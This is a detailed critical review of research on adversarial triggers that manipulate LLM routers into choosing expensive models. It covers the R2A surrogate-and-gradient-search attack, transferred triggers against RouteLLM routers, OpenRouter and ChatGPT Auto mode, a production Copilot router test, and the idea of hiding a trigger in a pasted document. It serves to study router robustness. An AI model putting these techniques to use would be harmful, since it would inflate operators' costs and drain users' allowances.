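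The comparison by Tang and colleagues also conflicts with both earlier studies of the score-based search, which found the BERT classifier easier to move than matrix factorization on MMLU. Their MMLU rates imply that the search moved a net 84% of matrix factorization's weak-model queries and 43% of the BERT classifier's. Their average rates imply 73% and 62%, respectively.

Shafran et al. and Zhang et al. agree that an attacker with access to the BERT classifier's scores can upgrade nearly all of its queries. They also agree that matrix factorization is the easiest router to push towards the weak model overall, and that the fine-tuned LLM is the hardest. But both groups ran the same search on the same four trained routers, so their agreement is evidence about those routers and not about router types. Testing the claim that neural-network routers are weaker would require several routers of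 each type, trained on the same data and calibrated to send the same share of queries to the strong model.

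## A surrogate trained on 120 decisions of the target

An attacker who cannot see a router's scores can often still see which model answered. Tang and colleagues designed an attack for this situation, called Route to Rome (R2A). They released it in April 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference. The attacker sends the target router 120 questions and records which model it picks for each, which cost $0.98 on OpenRouter.

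The attacker then fits a surrogate to these decisions and searches for a trigger on the surrogate, where the attacker has full access to scores and gradients. This produces a universal trigger of at most 30 tokens, tailored to one target, which the attacker appends to every query.

### Fitting the surrogate

The surrogate combines five open-source routers with a small trainable one. Two of the five, a BERT classifier and a fine-tuned LLM, come from RouteLLM. The other three are P2L, which ranks a large pool of models for each prompt; GraphRouter, which represents queries and models as a graph; and RouterDC, which learns by contrasting models that answer a query well with models that answer it badly. If one of the five is the target, Tang and colleagues remove it from the surrogate.

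These routers choose from different pools of models. To combine their scores, Tang and colleagues make one list of all the models that any of the routers knows and write each router's scores into it, with zeros for the models it lacks. A learned matrix W then converts the list into scores for the target's models. The surrogate's prediction for a query q is

p(q) = softmax(α₀z₀(q) + α₁Wz₁(q) + … + α₅Wz₅(q)),

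where z₁ to z₅ are the open-source routers' scores and z₀ holds the trainable router's scores for the target's models. The weights α cannot be negative and add up to one. The softmax function turns the combined scores into a probability for each model. Fitting adjusts the weights, the matrix and the trainable router until the surrogate assigns high probabilities to the models that the target picked. The open-source routers stay as they are.

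The trainable router starts from an embedding of the query with 384 numbers. The direct approach would be to learn 384 weights for each of the target's models. Tang and colleagues instead compress the embedding to 16 numbers, which all the models share, and learn 16 weights per model:

z₀(q) = E(q)AB,

where E(q) is the embedding, A is a 384 × 16 matrix and B is a 16 × M matrix for a pool of M models. This is a low-rank design, with a rank of 16. For a pool of 100 models it has 7,744 weights instead of 38,400. A router with fewer weights needs fewer examples to fit them, and each example costs a query to the target.

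The low-rank version has fewer weights than the direct version only for pools of at least 17 models. For a two-model router, it has 6,176 weights and the direct version has 768. With 16 models or fewer, the low-rank version also does not restrict what the router can learn, because A and B can reproduce any set of direct weights. Low rank therefore cannot explain the results on the RouteLLM routers, or on GraphRouter and RouterDC, whose pools have ten and seven models.

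With either design, the surrogate has far more weights than training decisions. On a two-model router, 120 decisions carry at most 120 bits of information, so most of the surrogate's information about routing must come from the existing routers and the embedding model. The decisions mainly help to choose among them.

The 120 questions include 40 each from MMLU, GSM8K and MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn conversations distinct from MT-Bench. None has a trigger attached, so the surrogate learns nothing directly about how the target reacts to strange text.

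### Searching with several gradients at once

The search looks for the trigger that maximizes the surrogate's average probability of choosing any strong model. It adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for finding text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests. In each round, it uses gradients to select the 256 most promising replacement tokens for each position in the trigger. It then makes 64 variants, each with one replacement drawn at random from these lists, and keeps the one that scores best on the surrogate. The search starts with one question and adds another whenever the trigger works on all the current ones.

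The gradient of the surrogate is a weighted sum of its members' gradients, and these can differ enormously in size. Suppose that replacing a token changes one router's scores by up to 50 and another's by up to 0.05 (made-up numbers). In a plain sum, the first router would decide nearly every replacement, even if fitting had given it a small weight because it resembles the target poorly. Tang and colleagues therefore rescale each router's sensitivities δ to lie between 0 and 1 before adding them:

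δ′ = (δ − δ_min)/(δ_max − δ_min).

Rescaling preserves each router's ranking of the possible replacements, and the fitted weights determine how much each ranking counts. The language models inside the routers split text differently, but the equations use the same tokens for all of them and do not show how to match tokens between vocabularies.

One round takes about 31.5 seconds on an Nvidia A6000 GPU. A search that ran to the limit of 3,000 rounds would take 26 hours, but most stop much earlier.

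### Results on six routers

Tang and colleagues tested the triggers on held-out questions from the three benchmarks used for fitting and on three others: SimpleQA (short factual questions), Arena-Hard (difficult requests from real users) and RouterArena (a mixture designed for testing routers). They compared R2A with a trigger found by the trial-and-error search of Shafran and colleagues. That trigger was built on similarity-weighted ranking and used without querying the target.

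The strong-model rates are hard to compare across targets because the routers start from different rates. A better measure is the net gain,

(s′ − s)/(1 − s),

where s and s′ are the strong-model rates before and after the attack. It equals the upgrade rate if there are no downgrades. In general it is u − ds/(1 − s), where u is the upgrade rate and d the downgrade rate, so it can be negative.

The table gives the strong-model rates, averaged over the six question sets, and the net gains calculated from them, all as percentages. "Request" is the sentence asking the model to think step by step. It is a useful control because it needs neither a search nor a surrogate.

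| Target | Rate, no trigger | Rate, zero-shot trigger | Rate, R2A | Net gain, request | Net gain, zero-shot trigger | Net gain, R2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 40 | 77 | 89 | 20 | 62 | 82 |
| Matrix factorization | 56 | 88 | 95 | −5 | 73 | 89 |
| GraphRouter | 64 | 63 | 87 | 3 | −3 | 64 |
| P2L | 67 | 59 | 74 | 21 | −24 | 21 |
| RouterDC | 72 | 87 | 94 | 25 | 54 | 79 |
| OpenRouter | 27 | 44 | 74 | 21 | 23 | 64 |

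R2A beat the zero-shot trigger on every router. Its net gain was 16 and 20 percentage points higher on the two RouteLLM routers, where the zero-shot trigger already worked well, having come from a router trained on the same data. On GraphRouter the difference was 67 points, because the zero-shot trigger did nothing useful there.

The zero-shot trigger backfired on P2L, lowering the strong-model rate from 67% to 59%, so at least 12% of the queries that would have gone to a strong model went to a weak one. The rate fell from 74% to 52% on both MMLU and RouterArena.

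R2A avoided the loss on P2L but did no better than the request to think step by step. Its net gain on P2L was about 64% on the three benchmarks used for fitting, but 8% on the other three. On OpenRouter, the gain fell less, from 80% to 47%. On the remaining four routers, the trigger worked at least as well on the new benchmarks, which supports the claim by Tang and colleagues that it generalizes, but only for those routers.

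A higher strong-model rate does not always raise the bill much. All seven of RouterDC's models are small, open models with seven or eight billion parameters, including the two that Tang and colleagues label strong. GraphRouter's strong group includes Mixtral 8x7B, the weak model for the RouteLLM routers. The results on these targets are therefore evidence about control over the router rather than about cost.

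Tang and colleagues also tested the two remaining RouteLLM routers. On the similarity-weighted ranking router, R2A raised the strong-model rate from 24% to 77%, compared with 64% for the hard-question attack of Lin and colleagues. On the fine-tuned LLM router, R2A raised the rate from 62% to 81%, and the hard-question attack raised it to 80%. R2A's 120 decisions and long search therefore added almost nothing on that router over the hard-question attack, which uses a readable phrase and needs no access to the target.

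### OpenRouter's shifting baseline

OpenRouter is the only commercial service in the main comparison, and its average does not show the large differences between sets of questions. The table gives the strong-model rates in percent.

| Questions | No trigger | Request to think step by step | Zero-shot trigger | R2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12 | 24 | 28 | 89 |
| GSM8K | 37 | 85 | 91 | 88 |
| MT-Bench-101 | 32 | 76 | 71 | 79 |
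| SimpleQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Arena-Hard | 57 | 43 | 54 | 61 |
| RouterArena | 25 | 23 | 20 | 93 |

On GSM8K and MT-Bench-101, a plain English sentence did about as well as either trigger. This could mean that almost any extra text moves these questions to a strong model, but the rates without a trigger vary too much between runs to be sure. Their standard deviations are 17 points on MMLU, 53 on GSM8K and 46 on MT-Bench-101, larger than the averages. With the R2A trigger, the standard deviations on the same benchmarks are four points or less.

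Tang and colleagues describe their results as averages over three runs. But in all three of these cases, the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the average, the ratio two runs would produce if one had sent no questions to a strong model. The other run would then have had rates of about 24%, 75% and 65%. If that run shows OpenRouter's normal behaviour, the average rate without a trigger was 41% rather than 27%. R2A's net gain would fall from 64% to about 55%, and the zero-shot trigger's from 23% to about 5%.

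The RouterArena result does not have this problem, because the rate without a trigger was the same in every run. R2A raised that rate from 25% to 93%, a net gain of 91%, on questions not used in the fitting or the search. This is the best evidence that the attack works on a commercial router. The zero-shot trigger slightly lowered the rate on the same questions.

The pool in this test included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests the test took place while NotDiamond's engine was choosing models for OpenRouter. Zero-shot triggers also had little effect on NotDiamond in 2024. If the engine was broadly similar then, fitting a surrogate to its decisions revealed a weakness that triggers from RouteLLM had mostly failed to exploit.

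### Removing parts of the attack

Tang and colleagues tested which parts of R2A matter by removing the trainable router and the gradient rescaling in turn. The table gives the resulting strong-model rates in percent. The rates without a trigger are averages over the three benchmarks used for fitting, calculated from the main results.

| Target | No trigger | Full attack | Without the trainable router | Without rescaling |
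|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterDC | 63 | 83 | 30 | 33 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 60 | 83 | 75 | 78 |
| Matrix factorization | 50 | 95 | 70 | 49 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 26 | 81 | 61 | 63 |

The original comparison leaves out the rates without a trigger. Without rescaling, the attack on matrix factorization left the strong-model rate at 49%, the same as with no trigger. On RouterDC, removing either part produced a trigger that apparently halved the strong-model rate, so a search on a poor surrogate can do worse than no attack.

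Both parts mattered much less on the fine-tuned LLM. The drops there, of five and eight points, are no larger than the differences between these figures and the main results, where the full attack averaged 77% on the same router and benchmarks.

Tang and colleagues present the comparison as a test of their low-rank design, but they removed the whole trainable router. The results therefore show only that the surrogate needs a component that can adapt to the target. Testing whether this component should be low-rank would require comparing it with a router that learns 384 weights per model directly.

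### The query budget and the bill

The number of decisions makes a large difference on at least one target, the BERT classifier. R2A reached a strong-model rate of 58% on it with 80 decisions and 87% with 120. The zero-shot trigger reached 77% without using any decisions, so an attacker who stopped at 80 would have done better with it.

Tang and colleagues tried budgets of 50 to 150 decisions and found little improvement beyond 120 for most targets. As the budget grew, the surrogate agreed with the target on more questions and the attack succeeded more often. They take this as a sign that a more faithful surrogate makes a better attack. That is plausible, but agreement on ordinary questions is an indirect measure, since two routers can agree on all of them and still react differently to a trigger.

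The $0.98 covers the queries, at about 0.8 cents each, but not the GPU time for the search. The operator could lose far more than that. Under attack, OpenRouter's average price per million tokens rose 2.7-fold on MMLU and 2.9-fold on RouterArena. If an ordinary question costs 0.8 cents and the attack multiplies that by 2.7, the operator pays about 1.4 cents extra per question, and after about 70 questions has lost more than the attacker spent on queries.

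The price per token doesn't account for changes in answer length. On RouterArena, the average answer grew from 356 to 740 tokens, which together with the higher price would make an answer about six times as expensive. Answers to SimpleQA questions shrank from 1,034 to 513 tokens, and those to Arena-Hard questions changed little in length. Tang and colleagues call the overall token overhead negligible, but the doubling on RouterArena would matter to anyone paying for the answers.

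### How much of the advantage comes from the 120 decisions

The zero-shot trigger and R2A differ in much more than access to the target, so the gap between them cannot be attributed entirely to the target's decisions.

Tang and colleagues placed every trigger at the end of the query, which they considered fairest. Shafran and colleagues designed their trigger for the beginning, and it lost up to 15 points on MMLU when they moved it, even when they had full access to the target's scores. R2A may also have benefited from longer triggers, since it allows up to 30 tokens. The older triggers normally have ten, and Tang and colleagues do not report using longer ones. When Shafran and colleagues doubled the length to 20 tokens, the average upgrade rate after transfer rose from 70% to 81%, and with 50 tokens it reached 84%. An improvement of this size would close more than half of the gap on the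 BERT classifier and matrix factorization.

The searches were also unequal. R2A can test up to 192,000 variants, compared with at most 3,200 for the older method. It tests them on real questions from three of the six evaluation sets, while the older search uses no questions.

The zero-shot results also come from a single surrogate and, it seems, a single trigger. In the earlier experiments, matrix factorization was a better surrogate than similarity-weighted ranking for attacking the BERT classifier, and triggers from the same surrogate varied widely in how well they transferred. A trigger that happened to transfer poorly could explain part of the failure on GraphRouter or P2L.

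The comparison also contradicts the claim by Tang and colleagues that the older attack depends on gradients or a known architecture, since they ran it on six targets without using any information from them. They left it out of the tests on the fine-tuned LLM and similarity-weighted ranking on the grounds that it had full access to both. It had full access only to similarity-weighted ranking, the router on which they had built the trigger, so the fine-tuned LLM would have been another zero-shot test.

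The surrogate excludes the target but can still include routers trained on the same preference data. It includes the fine-tuned LLM when the BERT classifier is the target, and both of them when matrix factorization is the target. This does not bias the comparison on the RouteLLM routers much, because the zero-shot trigger also came from a router related to the target. But it means that R2A's two highest net gains are for targets whose training data was already represented in the surrogate.

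GraphRouter has a less obvious connection to the surrogate. It reads queries with a version of MiniLM, a small embedding model, and so does the surrogate's trainable router, which is used for every target. The attacker may therefore have had gradients through nearly the same embedding model as the target's. That could explain why R2A succeeded on GraphRouter when every other method failed. Repeating the attack with a different embedding model in the trainable router would show whether the similarity was the reason.

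The experiments lack a control in which R2A uses none of the target's decisions. The attacker would give the open-source routers equal weights, run the same search for the same time and use the resulting trigger on the target. The difference between that result and the reported one would measure how much the 120 decisions help. The ablations suggest this difference would be large for RouterDC, where the surrogate failed without its trainable part, and small for the fine-tuned LLM.

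An attacker could also use the 120 queries more simply, for example by trying 12 ready-made triggers on ten questions each and keeping the best. Because the success of transferred triggers varies so much, this might achieve much of R2A's advantage on the RouteLLM routers without a search for new triggers. It would be less likely to help on P2L, where the one trigger tested did not work, unless others do.

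### Hand-written suffixes on a production router

The attack has prompted one developer to test its own system. *HyDRA* (2026) describes a router built for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The router estimates how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a request needs, then picks a model whose abilities match. Its developers added each of five short suffixes to 50 simple English prompts that the router had sent to cheap models. The suffixes claimed that the task was difficult or mentioned advanced technical topics.

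The best of the five suffixes, a list of demanding-sounding skills, moved 12% of the prompts to a top-tier model and raised the average cost 3.6-fold. None of the others moved more than 4%. A human reviewer compared 30 prompts with and without a suffix and found that the suffix never changed the underlying task. The reviewer judged 28 of the 30 suitable for a cheap model with or without the suffix.

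These rates are weak evidence of how the router would withstand R2A, because the developers wrote the suffixes by hand and fitted no surrogate. Tang and colleagues' closest equivalent is the request to think step by step, which also had modest effects on most routers.

The best suffix moved 12% of the prompts on the deployed router, which stores its parameters as eight-bit numbers to save computation. When the developers ran the original, more precise version of the router on the same prompts, the best suffix moved 34%. If rounding the parameters can change a router's response to a suffix this much, even an attacker who has the original parameters cannot assume that a trigger will work equally well on the deployed system.

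## A trigger carried from OpenRouter to GPT-5

Like OpenRouter, ChatGPT's Auto mode chose between models, but it did not show which one it had chosen. Tang and colleagues tried the OpenRouter trigger on Auto mode unchanged. Their result is the only one in these studies for a router whose choices the researchers could not see.

GPT-5 in ChatGPT had three modes. Instant mode answered immediately, Thinking mode reasoned about the problem first, sometimes for a minute or more, and Auto mode picked between the two. Instant thus corresponds to the weak model and Thinking to the strong one. Tang and colleagues drew 50 questions at random from the three question sets they had not used to build the trigger (SimpleQA, Arena-Hard and RouterArena) and gave each one to Auto with and without the trigger. They used temporary chats so ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations would not affect the answers.

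They give no date for the test. They built the trigger for an OpenRouter pool that included GPT-5.1, which became available in ChatGPT in November 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-5 itself from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Either the test took place between those dates, or "GPT-5" here means one of its successors.

### Why the test is zero-shot

Tang and colleagues built the trigger from OpenRouter's decisions and used nothing from ChatGPT, so it is zero-shot against GPT-5 but not against OpenRouter. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the models OpenRouter could pick, but OpenAI's router had no part in those decisions, so they contain no information about how it chooses.

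The transfer is also harder than transfer between RouteLLM routers, which share their training data. OpenRouter and OpenAI have no known training data in common. OpenRouter's router chose among models from many developers, while Auto chose between two modes of one product.

### The judge's preferences

Tang and colleagues had no routing decisions to count, so they used two indirect measures. In the first, a language model compared the answers to each question with and without the trigger. They expected the answers to improve if the trigger moved questions to Thinking. The model chose the answer to the triggered version 64% of the time overall, 64% for comprehensiveness, 64% for "empowerment" (how well an answer equips readers to form their own judgement) and 72% for diversity of perspectives.

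The overall rate of 64% is 32 of 50 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 76%. If the judge had picked answers at random, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur about one time in 15. The other two 64% results add little evidence because they come from the same pairs of answers. The diversity result, 36 to 14, is harder to explain by chance.

But diversity is also the criterion that gives the least evidence of which mode answered. The criteria come from LightRAG, a 2025 system for answering questions about large document collections, and none of them directly measures whether an answer is correct. Variety adds little to the answer to a SimpleQA question. Language models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers, and Tang and colleagues report neither the lengths of ChatGPT's answers nor the order in which the judge read them.

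### A fingerprint of Thinking

The second measure relies on differences between Instant's and Thinking's writing. Tang and colleagues collected answers from both modes and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the frequencies of words and of two- and three-word phrases, using up to 400,000 features. The classifier's estimated probability that an answer came from Thinking averaged 0.87 for known Thinking answers and 0.23 for known Instant answers. For Auto's answers, the estimate averaged 0.41 without the trigger and 0.69 with it.

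Tang and colleagues interpret this score as the probability that Auto chose Thinking. It needs a correction first, because a batch of answers written entirely by Instant would otherwise count as 23% Thinking. If Auto sends a share t of the questions to Thinking, and its answers resemble the known ones, the average score is

0.87t + 0.23(1 − t),

so t = (average score − 0.23)/0.64. This gives a Thinking share of about 28% without the trigger and 72% with it, a net gain of 61%.

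That would be a remarkable transfer, because the trigger's net gain on OpenRouter averaged 47% on the same three question sets, and triggers usually lose some of their effect on a new router. The higher figure on GPT-5 suggests that the classifier may have detected something besides rerouting. It could also be noise, since with only 50 questions, each share would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way even if the classifier were perfect.

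The formula is sound for averages, but it assumes that the two reference values apply to Auto's answers, which may not be true. Tang and colleagues do not say how many answers they used for training, or whether the reference averages come from answers the classifier had not seen. If it had seen them, the averages for new answers would probably be closer together. The formula also assumes that the trigger affects an answer's wording only by changing the mode. The table shows how the estimated shares, in percent, depend on these assumptions. The alternative values are made up for illustration.

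| Assumption | Thinking share without trigger | Thinking share with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reference averages of 0.87 and 0.23 apply | 28 | 72 |
| True averages are 0.80 and 0.30 | 22 | 78 |
| Trigger by itself adds 0.14 to each score | 28 | 50 |
| Trigger by itself adds 0.28 to each score | 28 | 28 |

The estimate is therefore fairly stable if the reference averages are somewhat off, but it depends heavily on how the trigger changes the wording. In the last row, the trigger reroutes no queries and still produces the scores that Tang and colleagues observed.

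The two measures are at least compatible. If the trigger moved 44% of the questions to Thinking and the judge had no preference on the rest, the judge would have to prefer the Thinking answer on about 82% of the moved questions to reach 64% overall. That is plausible, but Tang and colleagues did not report how often their judge prefers Thinking to Instant when each mode is selected by hand.

### What else the trigger could have changed

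Both measures are based on the answer, which added text can change even if the same model writes it. This is a particular concern with this trigger because its legible part resembles a request to decode a text, whereas most of the triggers that Tang and colleagues found are strings of word fragments. If Instant tried to follow that request, its answer would cover something that wasn't in the original question, which the judge might count as diversity. The answer might also describe the working step by step, in words that the classifier associates with Thinking.

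The same wording makes the case in which Auto did switch difficult to interpret. Decoding a text is harder than answering a trivia question, so Auto may have been right to send the combined request to Thinking. The attacker would still have obtained the more expensive mode, but by adding a harder task rather than making an easy one look hard.

Tang and colleagues ran one control to test whether the trigger itself affects answers. They used GPT-4 for every query, so routing could not affect the results, and compared its accuracy on GSM8K with and without a trigger. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.8% with the trigger built for the matrix factorization router and stayed at 89.7% with the one built for the BERT classifier. They conclude that the gains on GPT-5 came from rerouting.

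The control does not support that conclusion. It used a different model, two different triggers and mathematics questions, and it measured accuracy instead of the qualities that the judge assessed. In one of the two comparisons, the answers improved although the model stayed the same, which is what the control was meant to rule out. The sample is also unclear, because Tang and colleagues say they used 30 questions, but none of these percentages matches a whole number of correct answers out of 30. The two accuracies without a trigger differ by eight points, although both are for GPT-4 on unmodified questions.

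Tang and colleagues' most direct evidence is a single example, a question asking for the pressure of carbon dioxide at a given temperature and specific volume. Without the trigger, ChatGPT displayed no thinking time and gave a wrong answer of about 800 psi. With the trigger, it reasoned for 51 seconds and gave the correct answer, about 695 psi. A change of style would not easily explain this difference, but they do not report how many of the other 49 questions showed a similar difference.

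Even a long delay does not prove that the router changed models. GPT-5.1 Instant can reason for longer on hard prompts without switching to another model, as TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI product releases, reported in November 2025. If the test used that version or a later one, the trigger may have made Instant reason for longer. That would also raise OpenAI's running costs, but it would not be an attack on a router.

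### Evidence that would settle it

OpenAI's logs would show which mode answered each question. Without them, the best test would be to repeat the 50 questions with the trigger attached, once in Instant and once in Thinking, selecting each mode by hand. This would give a reference average for each mode. If the Instant answers still averaged about 0.23, the trigger's effect on wording could not explain the rise to 0.69. If they averaged 0.50, much of the rise would be unrelated to Auto. The judge could also compare Instant's answers with and without the trigger to show how much of the 64% arises when the mode stays fixed.

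Tang and colleagues could have counted how many of the 50 answers displayed a thinking time without further testing. The count would probably have been a minimum for the number of switches to reasoning, because a June 2026 OpenAI help article says ChatGPT does not always display brief reasoning after an automatic switch. They could also have asked ChatGPT after each answer which model was active. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT would identify the model when asked, although a log would be more reliable than a model's statement about itself.

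The test also lacks a comparison with other added text. On two of OpenRouter's question sets, a plain request to think step by step did about as well as the optimized trigger. If the same request had rerouted as many questions on GPT-5 as the trigger did, the result would show that added text affects Auto's routing, but not that the trigger transferred.

### Routing in ChatGPT since the test

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 as a "single auto-switching system". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said soon afterwards that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. OpenAI has since withdrawn automatic switching from most of ChatGPT.

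Users of the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan lost the router first, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept it. OpenAI announced in a release note of 11 December 2025, quoted by Gizmodo, that Free and Go users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

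In March 2026, OpenAI moved Auto out of the main menu and made it an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), which reproduces the release note. The Decoder connected the change with users' distrust of the router. Many had suspected OpenAI of using it to send expensive requests to cheaper models, whereas an attacker uses a trigger to get requests sent to more expensive ones.

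Since 6 August 2026, OpenAI has used one model for both instant answers and deeper reasoning on the Plus and Pro plans, where users set the amount of thought with a slider, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). On 14 September, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on these plans worldwide, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons. Asking it to "think harder" does not change the level set with the slider, according to an October edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

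*OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that the same arrangement was in place in late November, when OpenAI was moving ChatGPT to GPT-6.2. According to the current edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro users choose a thinking level, and Free and Go users press a button marked "Think". These plans no longer have an automatic choice between Instant and Thinking for a trigger to influence.

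Workplace plans kept automatic routing for longer. In June 2026, Auto still switched between Instant and Thinking for large organizations, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Administrators on one pricing plan could make Auto use a smaller reasoning model that consumed no credits. With that setting, a trigger would not have increased the organization's bill.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can still add reasoning when Instant is selected in ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies, unless the user turns this off. GPT-6 Sol provides both the instant answers and the longer reasoning, so ChatGPT now automatically chooses how much one model reasons. The extra reasoning may count against the user's allowance, and users can already select more reasoning from the menu, so they would gain little by adding a trigger to their own questions.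 If a trigger worked, an attacker could still hide it in a document to use up the allowance of someone who pastes that document into a chat.

Nobody has reported such a test, and the word-frequency classifier would probably be less useful in one. In August, OpenAI aimed to give quick and slow answers the same tone. If GPT-6 Sol follows that design, its word choice will be a weaker sign of how long it reasoned.

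## Why some attacks carry over and others do not

Any claim that an attack transfers needs a control, because a router may react to any strange text. Shafran and colleagues tried random ten-token strings, which can serve as that control. The table compares the upgrade rates of these strings with those of searched triggers, as percentages averaged over MT-Bench, MMLU and GSM8K. The last column gives the fraction of the search's gain over random tokens that remains on another router, calculated as (transferred − random)/(white-box − random).

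| Target | Random tokens | Transferred triggers | White-box triggers | Gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 68 | 81 | 96 | 46 |
| Matrix factorization | 24 | 66 | 93 | 61 |
| BERT classifier | 38 | 72 | 100 | 55 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 49 | 62 | 87 | 34 |
| All four | 45 | 70 | 94 | 52 |

By this measure, nearly two thirds of the apparent transfer comes from the routers' general reaction to odd text, and the rest comes from the search on the surrogate. The search adds about 42 points against matrix factorization, but only about 13 against similarity-weighted ranking and the fine-tuned LLM.

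Even the part that comes from the search need not be specific to the surrogate. Random strings vary widely in their effect. Against the BERT classifier on MT-Bench, they averaged 62%, and the standard error of ten points implies a standard deviation of about 32 points. Some of them probably did as well as the average transferred trigger, which reached 90%. The search may partly be selecting strings that would disturb any router.

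Strangeness alone is not enough, however. The search starts from ten copies of one punctuation mark. That string moved at most 21% of weak-model queries on MMLU and GSM8K, and none when the router was the BERT classifier. Random tokens, like most of the triggers that Shafran and colleagues publish, include fragments of program code and words from many languages. If routers go by a query's category, as earlier work on these designs found, such fragments could make a simple question look like a programming or translation task. That would also fit the weaker results when the search drew tokens according to their frequency in ordinary text. Comparing random code fragments with random English words would be an easy way to test this.

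### Instructions that backfire

The four plain instructions to treat a query as complex are a different kind of control because they are readable and make the attacker's aim explicit. The table gives their effects in percent, averaged over the four wordings and three benchmarks.

| Target | Upgrade rate | Downgrade rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 47 | 20 |
| Matrix factorization | 0 | 69 |
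| BERT classifier | 41 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 17 | 22 |

Overall, the instructions upgraded 26% of weak-model queries and downgraded 35% of strong-model ones. On a router that splits its traffic evenly, the average instruction would lower the strong model's share by about 4.5 percentage points. On the matrix factorization router, instructions that asked for the strong model caused downgrades almost as often as the white-box search designed to cause them, which had an average downgrade rate of 74%.

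One of the four, written by Google's Gemini, failed to carry over from one router to another. On the BERT classifier, it upgraded at least 98% of weak-model queries on every benchmark and downgraded none, but on matrix factorization it upgraded none and downgraded 50% to 100% of strong-model queries.

### Shared embeddings and shared training data

Zhang and colleagues give upgrade rates, in percent, for individual pairs of routers on GSM8K, so we can look for the effect of a shared embedding. When the surrogate and target are the same router, the result is white-box.

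| Surrogate | Target: similarity-weighted ranking | Target: matrix factorization | Target: BERT classifier | Target: fine-tuned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 89.6 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 42.2 |
| Matrix factorization | 81.1 | 99.2 | 92.6 | 36.2 |
| BERT classifier | 57.8 | 50.6 | 98.6 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 64.2 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

Similarity-weighted ranking and matrix factorization, the two routers that use an OpenAI embedding, are each other's best surrogates. Triggers from similarity-weighted ranking did 40 points better against matrix factorization than triggers from the other two surrogates did on average. In the opposite direction, the advantage was 20 points. In the results of Shafran and colleagues, averaged over three benchmarks, the corresponding advantages were 33 and 16 points.

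These two routers have a large advantage as surrogates only when one is used to attack the other. Against the BERT classifier and the fine-tuned LLM, which do not use an OpenAI embedding, they beat the remaining surrogate by only about five points and one point, respectively, in the later study, so they do not seem to be better surrogates for every target. Their shared embedding is the obvious explanation, although the two designs could also be similar in some other way.

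Shared training data cannot explain the differences among these pairs, because all four routers have it. Results from outside RouteLLM suggest that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. P2L was also trained on Chatbot Arena votes, yet Tang and colleagues' zero-shot trigger backfired on it. RouterDC was trained on models' scores on benchmark questions, and the same trigger had a net gain of 54% on it. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one trigger and the two routers differ in much besides their data, but the P2L result does count against the idea that similar data guarantees transfer.

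### Triggers fitted to a single query

Shafran and colleagues also transferred their single-query triggers between routers. In the white-box setting, fitting a trigger to each query raised the average upgrade rate from 94% to almost 100%. After transfer, it raised the rate only from 70% to 73%, and the rate fell in 13 of the 36 combinations of surrogate, target and benchmark. They suspect that the search overfits by exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate that the target lacks.

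Single-query triggers did nine or ten points better than universal ones against similarity-weighted ranking and the fine-tuned LLM, the two routers that random tokens disturb most. They did seven points worse against the BERT classifier and one point worse against matrix factorization. A trigger overfitted to its surrogate is still odd text, which may be enough to change the decision of a router that is sensitive to almost any odd text.

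The matrix factorization average combines two opposite results. When the search fitted triggers to single queries, the rate for triggers built on the fine-tuned LLM fell from 58% to 44%, while the rate for those built on similarity-weighted ranking rose from 88% to 99% (100% on MT-Bench, 96% on MMLU and 100% on GSM8K). A white-box search on matrix factorization itself gave the same rates on all three benchmarks.

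In the opposite direction, from matrix factorization to similarity-weighted ranking, the rate rose from 91% to 98%. Across all the other pairs, the extra computation raised the rate by about one percentage point. The search evidently exploits peculiarities of individual routers, but routers that use similar embeddings of the query share many of them.

This experiment used only one trigger per query, and some rates were calculated from few questions, so a difference of a few points for one pair means little. The consistency across pairs is more persuasive, since all nine rates against the fine-tuned LLM rose and eight of the nine against the BERT classifier fell.

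### Trigger length

Longer triggers narrow the gap between white-box and transfer attacks. Shafran and colleagues varied trigger length and reported the average upgrade rates, in percent, and the average number of rounds before the search converged.

| Tokens in the trigger | White-box | After transfer | Gap in points | Rounds | Rounds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.9 | 70.2 | 23.7 | 60 | 6 |
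| 20 | 95.8 | 81.3 | 14.5 | 70 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 14.0 | 100 | 2 |

With five tokens, the search could not change the routers' scores enough to make progress. Going from 10 tokens to 20 cut the share of failures after transfer from about 30% to 19%, but going from 20 to 50 cut it only to 16%.

The last column suggests why longer triggers transferred better. The search spent fewer rounds on each of their tokens, so it refined them less thoroughly. The average for 50 tokens equals the usual limit of 100 rounds, so if that limit applied, every run stopped before converging. The amount of disturbing text apparently matters more for transfer than careful refinement of each token. A longer trigger makes up more of the input, and its effect depends less on any one token that only the surrogate responds to.

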